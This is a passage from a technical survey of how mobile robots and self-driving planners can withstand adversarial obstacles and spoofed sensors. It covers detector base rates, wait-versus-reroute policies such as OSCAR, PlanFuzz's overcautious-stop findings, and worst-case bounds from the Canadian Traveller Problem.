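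Dash and colleagues also tested DeLorean against an adversary who knows its design and tries to corrupt the saved history. They did this on a simulated quadcopter with three kinds of false sensor data:

- Random errors of up to 5 m set off the alarm within one window, so the history stayed clean.
- A gradually growing error escaped detection in the first window and pushed the drone 3.28 m off course. The detector caught it about 15 seconds after it began, and the drone recovered.
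- An intermittent error escaped detection and caused a deviation of 2.1 m. The corrupted history had little effect, and the researchers count this run as a successful recovery too.

A deviation of 2.1 m hardly matters to a drone in open air, but it would send a robot in a warehouse aisle into the shelves. Dash and colleagues excluded obstacles in the vehicle's path from the study because a separate avoidance system can handle them. DeLorean therefore provides no direct evidence about false obstacles.

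Later tests suggest that the success rate depends heavily on the surroundings. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) trained a recovery controller to follow the vehicle's operating rules during an attack, such as staying 5 m from obstacles and inside a set boundary. During training, the controller earned more reward the better it followed the rules, while a second program learned to attack it. SpecGuard recovered 92% of vehicles from large, sudden sensor errors and 90% from stealthy ones, with no collisions even when recovery failed. In the same tests, DeLorean recovered 46% and 43%. The tests included city streets and other cluttered settings, and required the vehicle to finish within 5 m of its goal instead of 10 m. Of DeLorean's failures under the larger errors, 81% ended in a collision.

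SpecGuard was trained against a learning attacker, which is a good sign, but the final tests used errors that were constant or changed gradually. When the researchers attacked the satellite positioning and gyroscope together, SpecGuard broke at least one rule in 24% of missions, compared with about 14% for attacks on one sensor. The researchers excluded lidar spoofing. A vehicle that follows a rule to keep its distance from obstacles would presumably avoid a forged one too, as the adversary wants.

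The faster version of SpecGuard also waits for an alarm before it takes over. According to *Robust motion planning for mobile robots under attacks against obstacle localization*, most existing countermeasures depend on a detector in this way. They would do nothing about a real box that triggers no alarm, and they act unnecessarily after a false alarm. In a simulated wind of 15 km/h, the three detection methods that Dash and colleagues compared with DeLorean raised false alarms in 15% to 20% of attack-free missions. DeLorean's second check cut this to 5%, though that is only one mission in 20.

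### How much to trust an alarm

Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 obstacles is hostile, and a detector flags 90% of hostile obstacles and 1% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 obstacles:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 hostile | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 ordinary | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are correct, or about 8%. A robot that drove through every flagged obstacle would hit 999 ordinary ones. A fleet that meets 1,000 obstacles a day would have about ten such collisions a day.

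The robot has to judge separately whether somebody put an obstacle there on purpose and whether anything is physically there, because a hostile obstacle may also be solid. Driving through an obstacle because it seems deliberate is therefore unsafe, however accurately the robot detects intent. Only strong evidence that the space is empty, such as clear views from several working sensors, can justify driving through it. Evidence of intent should affect how the robot plans and whom it alerts, but not whether it avoids the obstacle.

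An alarm can be much more reliable when it is based on a run of suspiciously placed obstacles. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone is targeting the robot. Suppose also that an adversary who doesn't know about the detector puts 80% of obstacles in the 5% of positions that hinder the robot most, while 5% of ordinary obstacles land there by chance. Each obstacle in those positions then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. Three in a row multiply the odds by 4,096, which raises the probability of an attack to about 80%, enough to justify sending someone to look. An adversary who knows about the detector will avoid those positions, so the absence of such a run doesn't rule out an attack.

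### Comparing the responses

Each response has a cost when the obstacle is ordinary, and an adversary can exploit each one.

| Response | Cost with an ordinary obstacle | How an adversary can exploit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reroute | A needless detour if the obstacle soon moves | Force a long detour with one obstacle |
| Wait | Lost time if the obstacle stays | Leave a box that never moves |
| Slow down | Usually a few seconds | Slow down every trip |
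| Look again from another angle | Extra distance if the obstacle is real | Mix real obstacles with false ones |
| Ask a person | Staff time and a pause | Flood staff with alarms |
| Stop | The rest of the trip | Halt the robot with one object |
| Disregard | A collision | Put a solid object where the robot expects a false one |

A fixed response to each type of hazard is easy to exploit. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a robot that replans when it recognises an obstruction, and sounds a siren and notifies someone when it recognises a firearm. In tests, large printed pictures along the route reliably triggered the system, so an adversary could presumably trigger it with a poster.

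The choice between waiting and rerouting has the best experimental evidence. Sahak, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, developed a robot that learns how long different kinds of obstacle usually stay. When one blocks its route, the robot chooses how long to wait, W, by minimising its expected time to the goal:

J(W) = Σ p(τ) × A_clear(τ) + S(W) × A_avoid(W)

The sum covers every possible clearance time τ up to W, each with probability p(τ). A_clear(τ) is the total time to the goal if the obstacle clears at τ, S(W) is the chance that it is still there at W, and A_avoid(W) is the total time if the robot then takes another route. Suppose a person has an 80% chance of moving after 10 seconds and otherwise stays, and a detour adds 60 seconds. Waiting 10 seconds before rerouting adds 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 70 = 22 seconds on average, compared with 60 seconds for rerouting at once.

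When the robot leaves before an obstacle clears, it learns only that the obstacle stayed at least until then. OSCAR keeps these incomplete observations, since discarding them would make obstacles seem shorter-lived than they are. In one test, the true average remaining time was 246 seconds. OSCAR estimated 241 seconds with the incomplete observations and 206 without them.

Sahak and colleagues compared several policies in simulation, over 100 runs of 1,000 trips each:

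| Policy | Mean time to goal | Trips completed within an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always wait | 218 s | 100% |
| Always reroute | 265 s | 100% |
| Wait for people, reroute for objects | 211 s | 100% |
| Reroute and never retry a blocked link | 3,136 s | 13% |
| OSCAR | 161 s | 100% |
| Same method with the true probabilities | 159 s | 100% |

The policy that never retried a blocked link did so badly because the robot kept ruling out links until no route remained. An adversary could exploit such a policy by blocking each aisle for only a moment. A robot should therefore let its record of a blockage expire, or check the aisle again later.

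OSCAR needed fewer than 20 observations of each kind of obstacle to come within 1% of the best result, and it also improved over 50 trips with a real robot in a university atrium. However, the simulated obstacles appeared at random, independently of the robot, so the results don't cover an adversary. An adversary who knew the method could teach the robot to wait by removing a box after 50 seconds on several trips, and then leave the box in place. They could also block the way with whatever the robot waits longest for, which in the atrium was a person.

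A simple rule limits this damage without any forecast. The robot waits for D, the extra time that the detour takes, and then reroutes if the obstacle is still there. It loses only the waiting time if the obstacle clears sooner, and 2D if the obstacle stays. With perfect foresight, it would have lost D to an obstacle that stays, so the rule at most doubles the delay from any one blockage. A defender could combine the two methods by never letting OSCAR wait longer than D, which would limit the loss to 2D per blockage, whatever OSCAR had learned from the adversary.

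Slowing down delays the robot less. A robot that halves its speed from 0.5 to 0.25 metres per second over the last 6 m before a suspect obstacle loses 12 seconds. It has twice as long to examine the obstacle with its sensors over that distance, and it can stop in a shorter distance.

Looking again from another angle can reveal that an obstacle is fake, but not why someone left a real one. An adversary can also plan for these checks. Aksakalli and Ceyhan (2012), in *Optimal Obstacle Placement with Disambiguations*, study how to place real obstacles among false ones to make a traveller's route as long as possible, even when the traveller can check which are real. A robot should therefore consider the time and energy each check takes when deciding whether to look.

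Asking a person is practical if alarms are rare enough. In the base-rate example, a fleet that meets 1,000 obstacles a day would send staff about 11 alarms, or about 22 minutes of work at two minutes each. The robot should have a safe default in case nobody answers, because an adversary could set off many alarms at once.

### When the adversary wants the robot to stop

Stopping seems the safest response, but it can be exactly what the adversary wants. Wan and colleagues used a tool called PlanFuzz to find their nine flaws in self-driving planners. PlanFuzz starts from a rule based on normal driving, for example that a parked object completely outside the lane should not stop a car in that lane. It then repeats three steps:

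1. Add objects to a recorded driving scene, and move any that break the rule's conditions to the nearest position that satisfies them.
2. Run the planner and measure how close its code came to a decision to stop.
3. Keep the scenes that came closest, change them slightly, and try again.

If the planner stops even though every object meets the conditions, PlanFuzz has found a flaw. A planner may make the same decision in thousands of scenes and then suddenly stop, so PlanFuzz needs the measure in the second step to identify which of those scenes were close to failure.

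One of the flaws affected Apollo at four-way stops, where it waits for vehicles that arrived first. Apollo counted any bicycle within 5 m of the centre of a lane as waiting its turn, even one parked off the road. Apollo had timeouts to prevent endless waiting, but two parked bicycles defeated them, and the simulated car never crossed the empty junction. Wan and colleagues also recorded lidar data while a person drove a real car past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside a 3.5 m lane. When they ran Autoware on the recording, it decided to stop in every frame.

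Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine flaws to overcautious settings or logic, which are hard to fix without making collisions more likely. One of their suggestions, which they didn't test, is to reduce the safety margin at low speed. With its fixed margin of 40 cm on each side, Apollo treats a 2.7 m lane between boxes as blocked. A margin of 29 cm would leave 2.12 m, just enough for a car 2.11 m wide to pass slowly.

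People have also stopped robots on purpose, as Carolyn Marvin did in Philadelphia. Wan and colleagues cite reports that human drivers "bullied" self-driving cars, for instance by passing in front of Waymo cars whose overly cautious driving kept them waiting at stop signs.

Calling for help doesn't always end such a halt quickly. Wan and colleagues describe a video in which a Waymo car got stuck at traffic cones that were not blocking its way. As far as the video shows, nobody was trying to stop the car. It called remote operators twice, but their help made the problem worse, and a roadside team had to come. The incident added more than ten minutes to the trip.

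A robot that stops may also be easier to steal from. Dash and colleagues make a similar point about drones, which an attacker could capture if they land automatically after an alarm. A thief could place a box in a quiet corridor to make a delivery robot wait there. The robot could instead stop briefly, back away the way it came, and wait for help where staff can see it and it doesn't obstruct anyone. The adversary would then have to block the way back as well to trap it.

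## What replanning guarantees when routes are blocked

If an obstacle hasn't cleared after the robot has waited long enough, the robot must find another route, but the adversary may have blocked that one too. The total distance the robot travels then depends on the building's layout and on how the robot chooses among the routes that still look open. Researchers have proved worst-case limits on that distance, mostly for travellers on road networks.

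### Repairing a route

When a crate appears in an aisle, most of the map stays as it was, so running A* from scratch repeats a lot of work. Koenig and Likhachev (2002), in *D\* Lite*, presented a planner that keeps its last search and corrects only the part that matters. D* Lite searches backwards from the goal and stores g(s), the distance to the goal, for each cell s. It also stores a look-ahead value based on the cell's neighbours:

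rhs(s) = the smallest value of c(s, s′) + g(s′) over all neighbours s′

Here c(s, s′) is the cost of moving from s to s′. The stored and look-ahead values agree until the map changes. Suppose a cell is 6 steps from the goal through a neighbour that is 5 steps away, and a crate then blocks that neighbour. If the next-best neighbour is 7 steps away, the look-ahead value rises to 8 and no longer matches the stored 6. D* Lite queues such cells, corrects the most promising ones first, and checks their neighbours in turn. It stops as soon as it has a shortest route from the robot's position, and it processes each cell at most twice per repair.

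In *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*, Koenig and Likhachev timed D* Lite and two versions of A* on 500 random grids of 129 × 129 cells. In each grid, 40% of the cells were blocked, and the robot did not know in advance which ones. All the planning for a trip took 2.82 milliseconds with D* Lite and 7.29 milliseconds with the faster version of A*. They timed only the planning because every method moves the robot in the same way.

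The only benefit is therefore a saving of about 4.5 milliseconds, in which a robot moving at half a metre per second covers about 2 mm. If the same robot finds corridor A blocked after 18 m, it needs 36 seconds to drive back to the entrance, however quickly it computes the new route. Fast repair matters more on very large maps, where planning from scratch could take minutes, according to Koenig and Likhachev.

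D* Lite and repeated A* are both forms of greedy replanning, in which the robot always follows the shortest route not known to be blocked. If obstacles stay where they are, replanning must eventually end, because each failed plan reveals a blocked edge of the map and the robot can discover each edge only once. Mudgal, Tovey and colleagues (2005), in *Bounds on the Travel Cost of a Mars Rover Prototype Search Heuristic*, proved that on a grid of n cells the total distance travelled grows no faster than n log n. This is a weak guarantee for a warehouse. A hall 50 m square has a million cells of 5 cm, and even one 5 cm step per cell, without the log factor, comes to 50 km.

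### The Canadian Traveller Problem

A more useful limit depends on the number of blockages instead of the size of the map. In 1991, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis described a driver who has a complete road map but learns that snow has closed a road only on reaching one end of it. In a version called the k-Canadian Traveller Problem, snow closes at most k roads and leaves at least one route open. The blocking budget k counts closed edges (stretches of road or aisle between two junctions), not obstacles.

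Researchers score a strategy by its competitive ratio, the worst-case distance travelled divided by the shortest distance possible had the traveller known every blockage in advance. Westphal proved that no deterministic strategy, one that always makes the same choices from the same information, can guarantee a ratio below 2k + 1 on every map. The proof needs only a very simple map, which Beaudou, Bergé and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted and arbitrarily weighted outerplanar graphs*. It has k + 1 identical corridors from start to goal, each of length L. The adversary works out which k corridors the robot will try first and blocks them at the far end. The robot drives 2L for each failure and L for the last corridor:

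(2kL + L) / L = 2k + 1

A simple strategy achieves this ratio on any map. Bampis, Escoffier and Xefteris (2022), in *Canadian Traveller Problem with Predictions*, call it Backtrack. The robot takes the shortest route, returns to the start whenever it meets a blockage, and then takes the shortest route that avoids every blockage found so far. The best open route is always one of its options, so it never chooses a longer one. Each failed attempt therefore adds at most twice the length of the best open route, and there are at most k failed attempts. The robot doesn't need to know k.

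The limit is 3 with one blockage and 7 with three. In the opening example, the aisles were 20 m and 24 m long, and a crate blocked the far end of the shorter one. The robot drove 64 m when 24 m would have been enough, a ratio of 2.7.

Choosing routes at random helps against an adversary that fixes the blockages in advance. On the k + 1 identical corridors, a robot that tries them in random order enters k/2 blocked corridors on average, so its expected distance is 2L × k/2 + L, or (k + 1)L. Westphal proved that no randomised strategy can guarantee a better ratio than k + 1. *An optimal randomized online algorithm for the k-Canadian Traveller Problem*, by Bender and Westphal, gives a strategy that achieves this ratio when the routes share no junctions between the start and the goal.

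*Canadians Should Travel Randomly*, by Demaine, Huang and colleagues, gives a strategy for general maps with a ratio of about 1.71k + 1, the best in the paper. The robot returns to the start after each failure and chooses partly at random among routes up to 41% longer than the shortest. Adding randomness to an ordinary planner may not be enough. Hahn and Xefteris, in *The Covering Canadian Traveller Problem Revisited* (2023), cite a proof that "memoryless" randomised strategies cannot do substantially better than 2k. A reactive adversary can still force a ratio of 2k + 1 on the identical corridors by waiting to see which one the robot enters and then blocking its far end.

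### The cost of greedy replanning

Greedy replanning has a much worse guarantee than returning to the start after every blockage, even though returning seems wasteful and robots don't normally do it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2008), in *The canadian traveller problem and its competitive analysis*, proved that greedy replanning has a competitive ratio of 2^(k+1) − 1 on general maps.

In the worst case, each time the robot is blocked, it finds another route slightly shorter than going back to the open one. Suppose the shortest route is 20 m and a second route, always open, is a few centimetres longer. The robot drives 20 m along the first route and finds it blocked just before the goal. Going back and taking the open route would mean driving just over 40 m, but another route from where it stands is exactly 40 m, so it takes that one. This is also blocked just before the goal. Going back would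 now mean driving just over 80 m, and again another route is exactly 80 m. After a third blockage, the robot takes a final route of 160 m. It has driven 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 = 300 m to reach a goal that was originally 20 m away.

Xu and colleagues also give a remedy called the comparison strategy. At each blockage, the robot compares the shortest remaining route from its position with the shortest open route from the start. If the route from its position is longer, it returns to the start. In the example, the robot would compare 40 m with 20 m after the first blockage, turn back, and arrive after about 60 m. The strategy has the same ratio as Backtrack, 2k + 1, but lets the robot take short detours.

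| Strategy and conditions | Ratio | k = 3 | k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy replanning, any map | 2^(k+1) − 1 | 15 | 2,047 |
| Backtrack or comparison, any map | 2k + 1 | 7 | 21 |
| Demaine and colleagues, any map, fixed adversary | 1.71k + 1 | 6.1 | 18.1 |
| Bender and Westphal, separate routes, fixed adversary | k + 1 | 4 | 11 |

Few buildings contain a series of routes as bad as the one above. Xu and colleagues show that if each blockage multiplies the remaining distance by at most α, greedy replanning has a ratio of at most α^k. With three blockages, this bound is lower than 2k + 1 whenever α is below 1.91. City streets often meet this condition, because the next street is nearly as short. The condition fails in a long corridor when the blockage appears near the end, which is where timed injection does the most harm. At 18 m along corridor A, for example, the robot has 2 m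 left, and a blockage raises the remaining distance to 42 m, a factor of 21.

### Regular grids of aisles

Many warehouses and city centres look more like a grid than a set of separate corridors. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (Chernyshev, Marin and Pyrko, 2026) derives what is guaranteed on a regular grid, where every segment between neighbouring junctions has the same length. The grid must also be "solid", with no holes larger than one square.

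They first showed that greedy replanning has a ratio of at least (2k + 1)/5 on such grids. In their construction, the goal lies three segments east of the start. The robot drives one segment east to the first junction and finds the segments to the east and south blocked. A detour to the north appears to be 4 segments long, while going back and around by the south would take 6. So the robot goes north, and at the next junction the segment to the east is blocked again. The northern detour is now 5 segments long and the southern one 7. However far north the robot goes, continuing looks two segments shorter than turning back.

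The adversary uses one blockage for the southern segment and k − 1 for the eastern ones. The robot crosses above the last blockage and comes back down, driving 2k + 1 segments in total. The southern route from the start would have taken 5 segments. With k = 10, the robot drives 21 segments, which is 21/5 = 4.2 times the length of the southern route.

The comparison strategy does better here. At the third junction, the northern detour is 6 segments long and the southern route from the start is only 5, so the robot turns back. It drives 3 segments out, 3 back and 5 to the goal, or 11 in total. But an adversary who knew about the comparison could arrange the ten blockages differently, and the general guarantee for k = 10 is only 21.

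Xu and colleagues earlier found that greedy replanning has a ratio of at most 3 on rectangular grids. Their result assumes few blockages relative to the trip's length, whereas the construction above uses ten blockages on a trip of three segments. For a start and goal n segments apart on the same street, they give a ratio of (n + 2(k + 1))/(n + 2). With n = 20 and k = 3, the ratio is 28/22, or about 1.27. Greedy replanning is therefore a reasonable choice on a regular grid if trips are long and the adversary can block only a few aisles.

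For larger budgets, Chernyshev and colleagues designed Doubling-FollowWall, a strategy that limits how far the robot explores in one area before it considers others. Beaudou and colleagues had used a similar limit on layouts where every junction lies on the outer edge of the map, such as a ring corridor with a few cross passages. Their robot explores one side of the ring for 1 segment, the other for 2, the first for 4, and so on. If all segments are equally long, the ratio is at most 9 however many blockages there are, which is lower than 2k + 1 when k is at least 5.

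On a grid, Doubling-FollowWall works as follows:

1. Draw a square around the start that is large enough to contain the goal, and ignore everything outside it.
2. Follow a shortest route until a segment turns out to be blocked.
3. Explore the whole cluster of blockages around that segment by visiting every junction that touches a blocked segment and every junction next to one of those.
4. Rejoin the original route at the reachable point closest to the goal, and continue.
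5. If the square contains no open route, return to the start, double the size of the square and try again.

The fourth step always works on a solid grid if the square contains an open route, because the junctions around the cluster then form an open path past it. Each blockage adds at most eight junctions to explore, so the robot crosses a square in about N + C × k segments, where N is the distance to the goal without blockages, k is the number of blockages and C is a constant. A square with sides comparable to N has room for only about N² blockages, so N must be at least about √k. Dividing the total by N therefore gives a ratio that grows like √k. To force the robot into a larger square, the adversary must use enough blockages to cut off the goal within the smaller one, which also makes the shortest open route longer.

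No deterministic strategy can do fundamentally better. The proof uses an 11 × 11 grid of junctions where every north–south segment is closed except those on the western and eastern sides, and all but one of the eastbound aisles are blocked at their last segment. The robot must get from one corner to the opposite one, so it may have to drive almost to the end of ten aisles before it finds the open one. These 100 blockages give a ratio of at least 10, the square root of 100.

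These results describe growth for large k, but the constant matters when k is small. In the construction with ten blockages, the first square contains 24 junctions that touch a blockage or are next to a junction that does. Visiting them all takes at least 23 segments, more than the 21 that greedy replanning needs. A robot that stopped exploring as soon as it reached the goal might do better, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Chernyshev and colleagues present no simulations, so a defender who faces only a few blockages has no reason yet to prefer their strategy.

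The guarantee also disappears on less regular layouts. If the grid has large holes, no deterministic strategy has a ratio below 2k − 1. Chernyshev and colleagues prove this with two vertical aisles joined by k + 1 long horizontal ones, much like a warehouse with long racks and no cross aisles. With k = 10 and horizontal aisles of 400 segments, the adversary blocks the far ends of the first ten that the robot tries. The robot drives at least 8,000 segments when 420 would have been enough, a ratio of 19. Unequal lengths have the same effect as holes, because cross aisles that are extremely slow or roundabout take too long to be useful.

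### Applying the bounds to a robot

In the theory, k is the number of blocked edges, and a single obstacle on a costmap can block many of them. With 5 cm cells and a robot radius of 24 cm, one occupied cell keeps the robot's centre out of about 70 cells, which removes more than 140 edges from a grid that joins each cell to its four neighbours. With k = 140, 2k + 1 is 281, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

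The defender should instead use a map of aisles and junctions. A crate in an aisle removes one edge, and a crate in the middle of a four-way junction removes four. If the robot marks the whole junction as closed when it first detects the crate, it returns to the start at most once per obstacle, and Backtrack's limit of 2k + 1 holds, where k is the number of obstacles. If the robot marks only the aisle it came from, it may approach the same crate from all four sides.

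A robot can also see ahead, which the theory doesn't allow for. On the k + 1 identical corridors of length L, a robot that detects a crate from r metres away turns round earlier, and the ratio falls to

1 + 2k(L − r)/L

For three blocked corridors of 20 m and a sensor range of 6 m, this is 5.2 instead of 7. The benefit may be smaller on a grid of racks, because in the construction that defeats greedy replanning, each crate can stand just inside a side aisle, where a rack corner hides it until the robot reaches the junction. Sensor range also gives little protection against timed injection into the map, as the earlier corridor example showed.

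### Reacting to the robot and closing the way back

In theory, an adversary who watches a robot following a deterministic strategy is no more dangerous than one who places obstacles in advance, as long as each edge keeps the state in which the robot first finds it. *Canadian Traveller Problems in Temporal Graphs* (Bellitto, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) models the problem as a game with this rule. When the traveller first reaches a junction, an opponent called Blocker decides which of the adjoining edges are blocked and can't change the decision later.

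A fixed adversary who knows the robot's strategy can simulate this game in advance, choosing what to block at each junction and working out the robot's next move until it reaches the goal. The adversary then places all the chosen blockages before the real run. The robot finds them in the same order as in the simulation, so it makes the same moves and drives the same distance. Chernyshev and colleagues use this argument in their proof for grids with holes, where the fixed blockages are the first k that the robot would run into.

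The argument requires the adversary to predict the robot's route perfectly. A passing person or a slightly different scan can change a real robot's route, and the crates may then stand in aisles that the robot never enters. An adversary that watches the robot doesn't need to predict its route. The argument also fails if the robot uses a randomised strategy, because the fixed adversary can't know the robot's choices in advance.

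The rule that an open edge stays open matters far more. Suppose an adversary has two crates for corridor A, which is 20 m long and has no side exits. If both are there from the beginning, at 1 m and 18 m, the robot meets the nearer one, turns back, and takes the 24 m corridor B, for a total of 26 m. But if the adversary adds the crate at 18 m as the robot approaches that point, and then puts the other at 1 m while the robot is deep in the corridor, the robot is trapped and never arrives. The limit for two blockages is 5 times the best open distance, or 120 m, but it doesn't hold here because Backtrack relies on the way back being open.

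Bellitto and colleagues studied maps that change with time, such as a train network in which each connection exists only at certain moments. On an unchanging map, a traveller can always reach the goal despite k blockages if there are k + 1 routes that share no edge. This condition is not enough on a changing map, because connections disappear while the traveller is elsewhere.

They also show how much early information can matter. In a simplified version of their example, a robot at a junction can wait there for passage X or drive now to passage Y. Both passages open in a minute, but the adversary can block one of them. If the robot learns at the junction whether X will be blocked, it always gets through, because it can wait if X will open and otherwise drive to Y, which the adversary can no longer block. If it learns of a blockage only when the passage should open, the adversary can block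 whichever passage the robot chose. In a warehouse, other robots or ceiling cameras could provide this information early.

The connections in this work follow a timetable that the traveller knows, so an adversary who closes aisles at will is stronger than Blocker. But the paper contains a method that suits a site with one-way aisles and no loops, where the robot never turns back. For each junction v, it calculates π_i(v), the longest distance that the robot may still have to drive if the adversary has i blockages left. For one blockage, it is the larger of two numbers:

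- the smallest value of d(v, u) + π₁(u) over the next junctions u, in case the adversary saves the blockage for later;
- the second-smallest value of d(v, u) + π₀(u), in case the adversary blocks the best way out of v.

Suppose three aisles lead out of a junction and at most one blockage remains. The distances to the goal through them are 20, 24 and 30 m without further blockages, and up to 35, 28 and 31 m with one. If all three aisles are open at the junction, the best worst-case distance is 28 m, through the second aisle. If the first aisle is blocked there, no blockages remain and the best distance is 24 m. The robot can therefore guarantee 28 m by taking the second aisle if it is open. The calculation runs backwards from the goal and is fast even when many blockages are allowed. Closing an aisle behind this robot does not affect the guarantee, but an obstacle that appears ahead after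 the robot has entered an aisle still breaks it. The exact calculation is much harder in general, and Bellitto and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard on ordinary two-way maps even with only four blocked edges.

### Obstacles that come and go

An adversary who forges an obstacle or injects one into the map can remove it just as easily, and so can use it many times. *A risk-reward competitive analysis for the recoverable Canadian traveller problem* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2008) studies roads that reopen after a time the traveller doesn't know. An adversary who controls when the roads reopen can keep a greedy robot driving back and forth, which is called route oscillation.

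Suppose the robot is 10 m along corridor A when an obstacle appears just ahead, so it turns back towards B. After it has driven 5 m, the obstacle disappears. The robot has 15 m to go through A and 29 m through B, so it turns round. When it reaches the 10 m point, the obstacle comes back. Each cycle adds 10 m of driving, or 20 seconds at half a metre per second, and the adversary can repeat it for as long as the battery lasts. D* Lite would handle every change correctly and turn the robot round a little sooner, but the cycle would continue. The proof that greedy replanning must end doesn't apply here, because it relies on the robot learning about each edge only once.

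Replanning can also lead to reversals without an adversary. *Safe Mission Planning under Dynamical Uncertainties* (2020) compared D* Lite with a planner that predicts how hazards will change, using a simulated robot that could see only two cells ahead. When a hazard blocked its way, the D* Lite robot sometimes turned back, and could do so several times in one trip. The D* Lite robot completed 30.0% of its missions safely, compared with 38.7% for the robot with predictions. The hazards did not respond to the robot, so an adversary could presumably cause more reversals.

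One remedy is to have the robot switch from an open route only when another is shorter by at least m metres. This prevents reversals over small differences, but a fixed m doesn't stop the attack above. In that attack, returning to A saved 14 m when the obstacle disappeared. If the defender sets m to 15 m, the adversary can remove the obstacle sooner, when the robot has driven back only 4 m and returning to A would save 16 m. Each cycle is then shorter, but the robot still makes no progress.

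The robot can break the cycle by doubling m after every voluntary change of route. At p metres along A, returning to A instead of going on to B saves

(p + 24) − (20 − p) = 2p + 4 metres

This is never more than 44 m. If m starts at 4 m and doubles to 8, 16, 32 and then 64 m, the robot can return to A at most four times. Even if the adversary puts the obstacle at the end of A and times every change perfectly, the cycles add at most 40 + 36 + 28 + 12 = 116 m to the 64 m for a permanent obstacle. The total is at most 180 m, as long as B stays open.

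This limit has a drawback when nobody is attacking. If a person steps in front of the robot and moves away several times, the robot may end up taking B even though A is clear. Resetting m at the end of each trip keeps this drawback small.

### An adversary with unlimited obstacles

All the limits so far depend on a finite budget or on an adversary who must leave some route open. John Conway's angel problem removes both conditions. An angel and a devil take turns on an infinite chessboard. An angel of power p flies to any square a chess king could reach in p moves, and it may pass over destroyed squares but not land on one. The devil then permanently destroys any one square. The devil wins if the angel has nowhere to go, and the angel wins if it can escape forever.

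An angel of power 1 moves like a chess king, and the devil can always trap it. For decades, nobody knew whether an angel of any power could escape. Around 2007, András Máthé and Oddvar Kloster independently proved that power 2 is enough, even though the devil can place obstacles far away, long before the angel gets there.

For a robot, power corresponds roughly to how far it drives for each obstacle the adversary adds. For the small vehicle, which has a 24 cm radius, one occupied cell blocks a patch about half a metre wide. At half a metre per second, the vehicle crosses one such patch every second. An adversary who adds one obstacle per second resembles a devil facing an angel of power 1, and one who adds an obstacle every two seconds resembles a devil facing an angel of power 2. Malicious software can add obstacles much faster than that, while a person carrying boxes is usually slower.

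The comparison with the angel overstates the robot's chances. The robot can't fly over obstacles, and a building's walls already block some of the routes the devil would otherwise have to block. In corridor A, two crates are enough to trap the robot at any speed. A delivery robot also has to reach a particular place, while the angel only has to keep moving. An adversary with unlimited obstacles can wall in the goal instead of trapping the robot, and then no rule for choosing routes can get the parcel there.

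## Choosing a route that has short detours

If an obstacle blocks a robot deep in a corridor without exits, the robot has to drive back out, whatever replanning rule it uses. Before the run, the defender can avoid much of this extra driving by choosing a route with short detours all along it.

*The Online Replacement Path Problem* (Adjiashvili and Senatore, 2012) shows how to find a route with short detours when one edge of the map may be blocked. In the older replacement path problem, the traveller learns which edge is blocked before leaving and only needs the shortest way around it. In the online version, the traveller discovers the blockage only on trying to cross the edge, which closely matches a late injection.

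### Robust length

The robust length of a route P is the longest total distance that one blockage can force on a robot that sets out along P:

R(P) = max{ ℓ(P), max over e of [ g(u) + D_e(u) ] }

Here ℓ(P) is the length of the route when nothing is blocked. The inner maximum runs over every edge e of the route, and u is the end of e that the robot reaches first. g(u) is the distance the robot has travelled to reach u, and D_e(u) is the length of the shortest path from u to the goal that avoids e.

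In the two-corridor example, the defender divides the 20 m corridor A into 2 m edges. The worst edge to block is the last one, which begins at 18 m. A blockage there makes the robot travel a total of 60 m, which is the robust length of A. Corridor B is 24 m long and has detours of at most 6 m, so its robust length is 30 m. Choosing B therefore adds 4 m to an ordinary trip but halves the worst-case distance.

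Whether the extra 4 m through B is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If an adversary attacks at the worst position on a share p of trips, the robot travels an average of 20 + 40p metres through A and 24 + 6p metres through B, so B is shorter on average only if p is above about 12%. A defender who cares more about avoiding occasional very late deliveries than about the average should choose B even if attacks are rare.

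A longer route is not necessarily safer. In the opening example, where neither aisle had side exits, the robust lengths are 64 m for the 20 m aisle and 68 m for the 24 m aisle. A defender who had calculated these lengths would have kept the robot in the shorter aisle.

The calculation takes the maximum over every edge of the route, so it covers an adversary who knows the defence. Someone who knows the route and can block one edge can't make the robot drive farther than the robust length, as long as the obstacle stays in place and the map is otherwise correct.

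### Working outward from the goal

The algorithm resembles Dijkstra's, but each junction's label y is the best worst-case distance to the goal instead of the ordinary distance.

1. For each edge and each of its ends, compute the detour distance D.
2. Give the goal a label of 0 and every other junction a label of infinity.
3. Take the unfinished junction u with the lowest label and make that label final.
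4. For each unfinished neighbour v of u, calculate max{ ℓ(vu) + y(u), D_vu(v) }. If the result is lower than v's current label, replace the label and record u as the next step from v.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every label is final.

The maximum in step 4 covers both of the adversary's options at v. If the adversary blocks the edge to u, the robot has to take the detour, D_vu(v). If the edge is open, the robot drives to u and faces a worst case of y(u) from there.

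At the 18 m mark in corridor A, the remaining edge is 2 m long and the detour is 18 + 24 = 42 m, so the label is max{2, 42} = 42 m. The entrance to the corridors gets a label of 30 m through B. Since 30 is less than 42, the algorithm finalises the entrance first and never has to search back through A.

A separate search for every edge in step 1 would be slow on a large map. Adjiashvili and Senatore use the fact that the shortest routes to the goal form a tree. When a tree edge fails, the junctions behind it can reach the goal only by crossing some edge outside the tree. For each outside edge vw, the algorithm calculates

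c = d(v) + ℓ(vw) + d(w)

where d is the ordinary distance to the goal. The best detour from u is the smallest c among the outside edges that get around the failure, minus d(u). In the example, the two corridors form a loop of 44 m, so c is 44 m. The 18 m mark is 2 m from the goal, which gives a detour of 44 − 2 = 42 m, as before.

Sorting the values of c takes most of the time, and the calculation runs in O(m log n) time for a map with n junctions and m edges. Doubling the size of the map slightly more than doubles the work. One run gives the best next step towards one goal from every junction, so a warehouse can compute the labels once for each delivery point. The fast version of step 1 works only for two-way aisles. With one-way aisles, the basic method needs about n ordinary shortest-route searches, which is still practical for a few hundred junctions.

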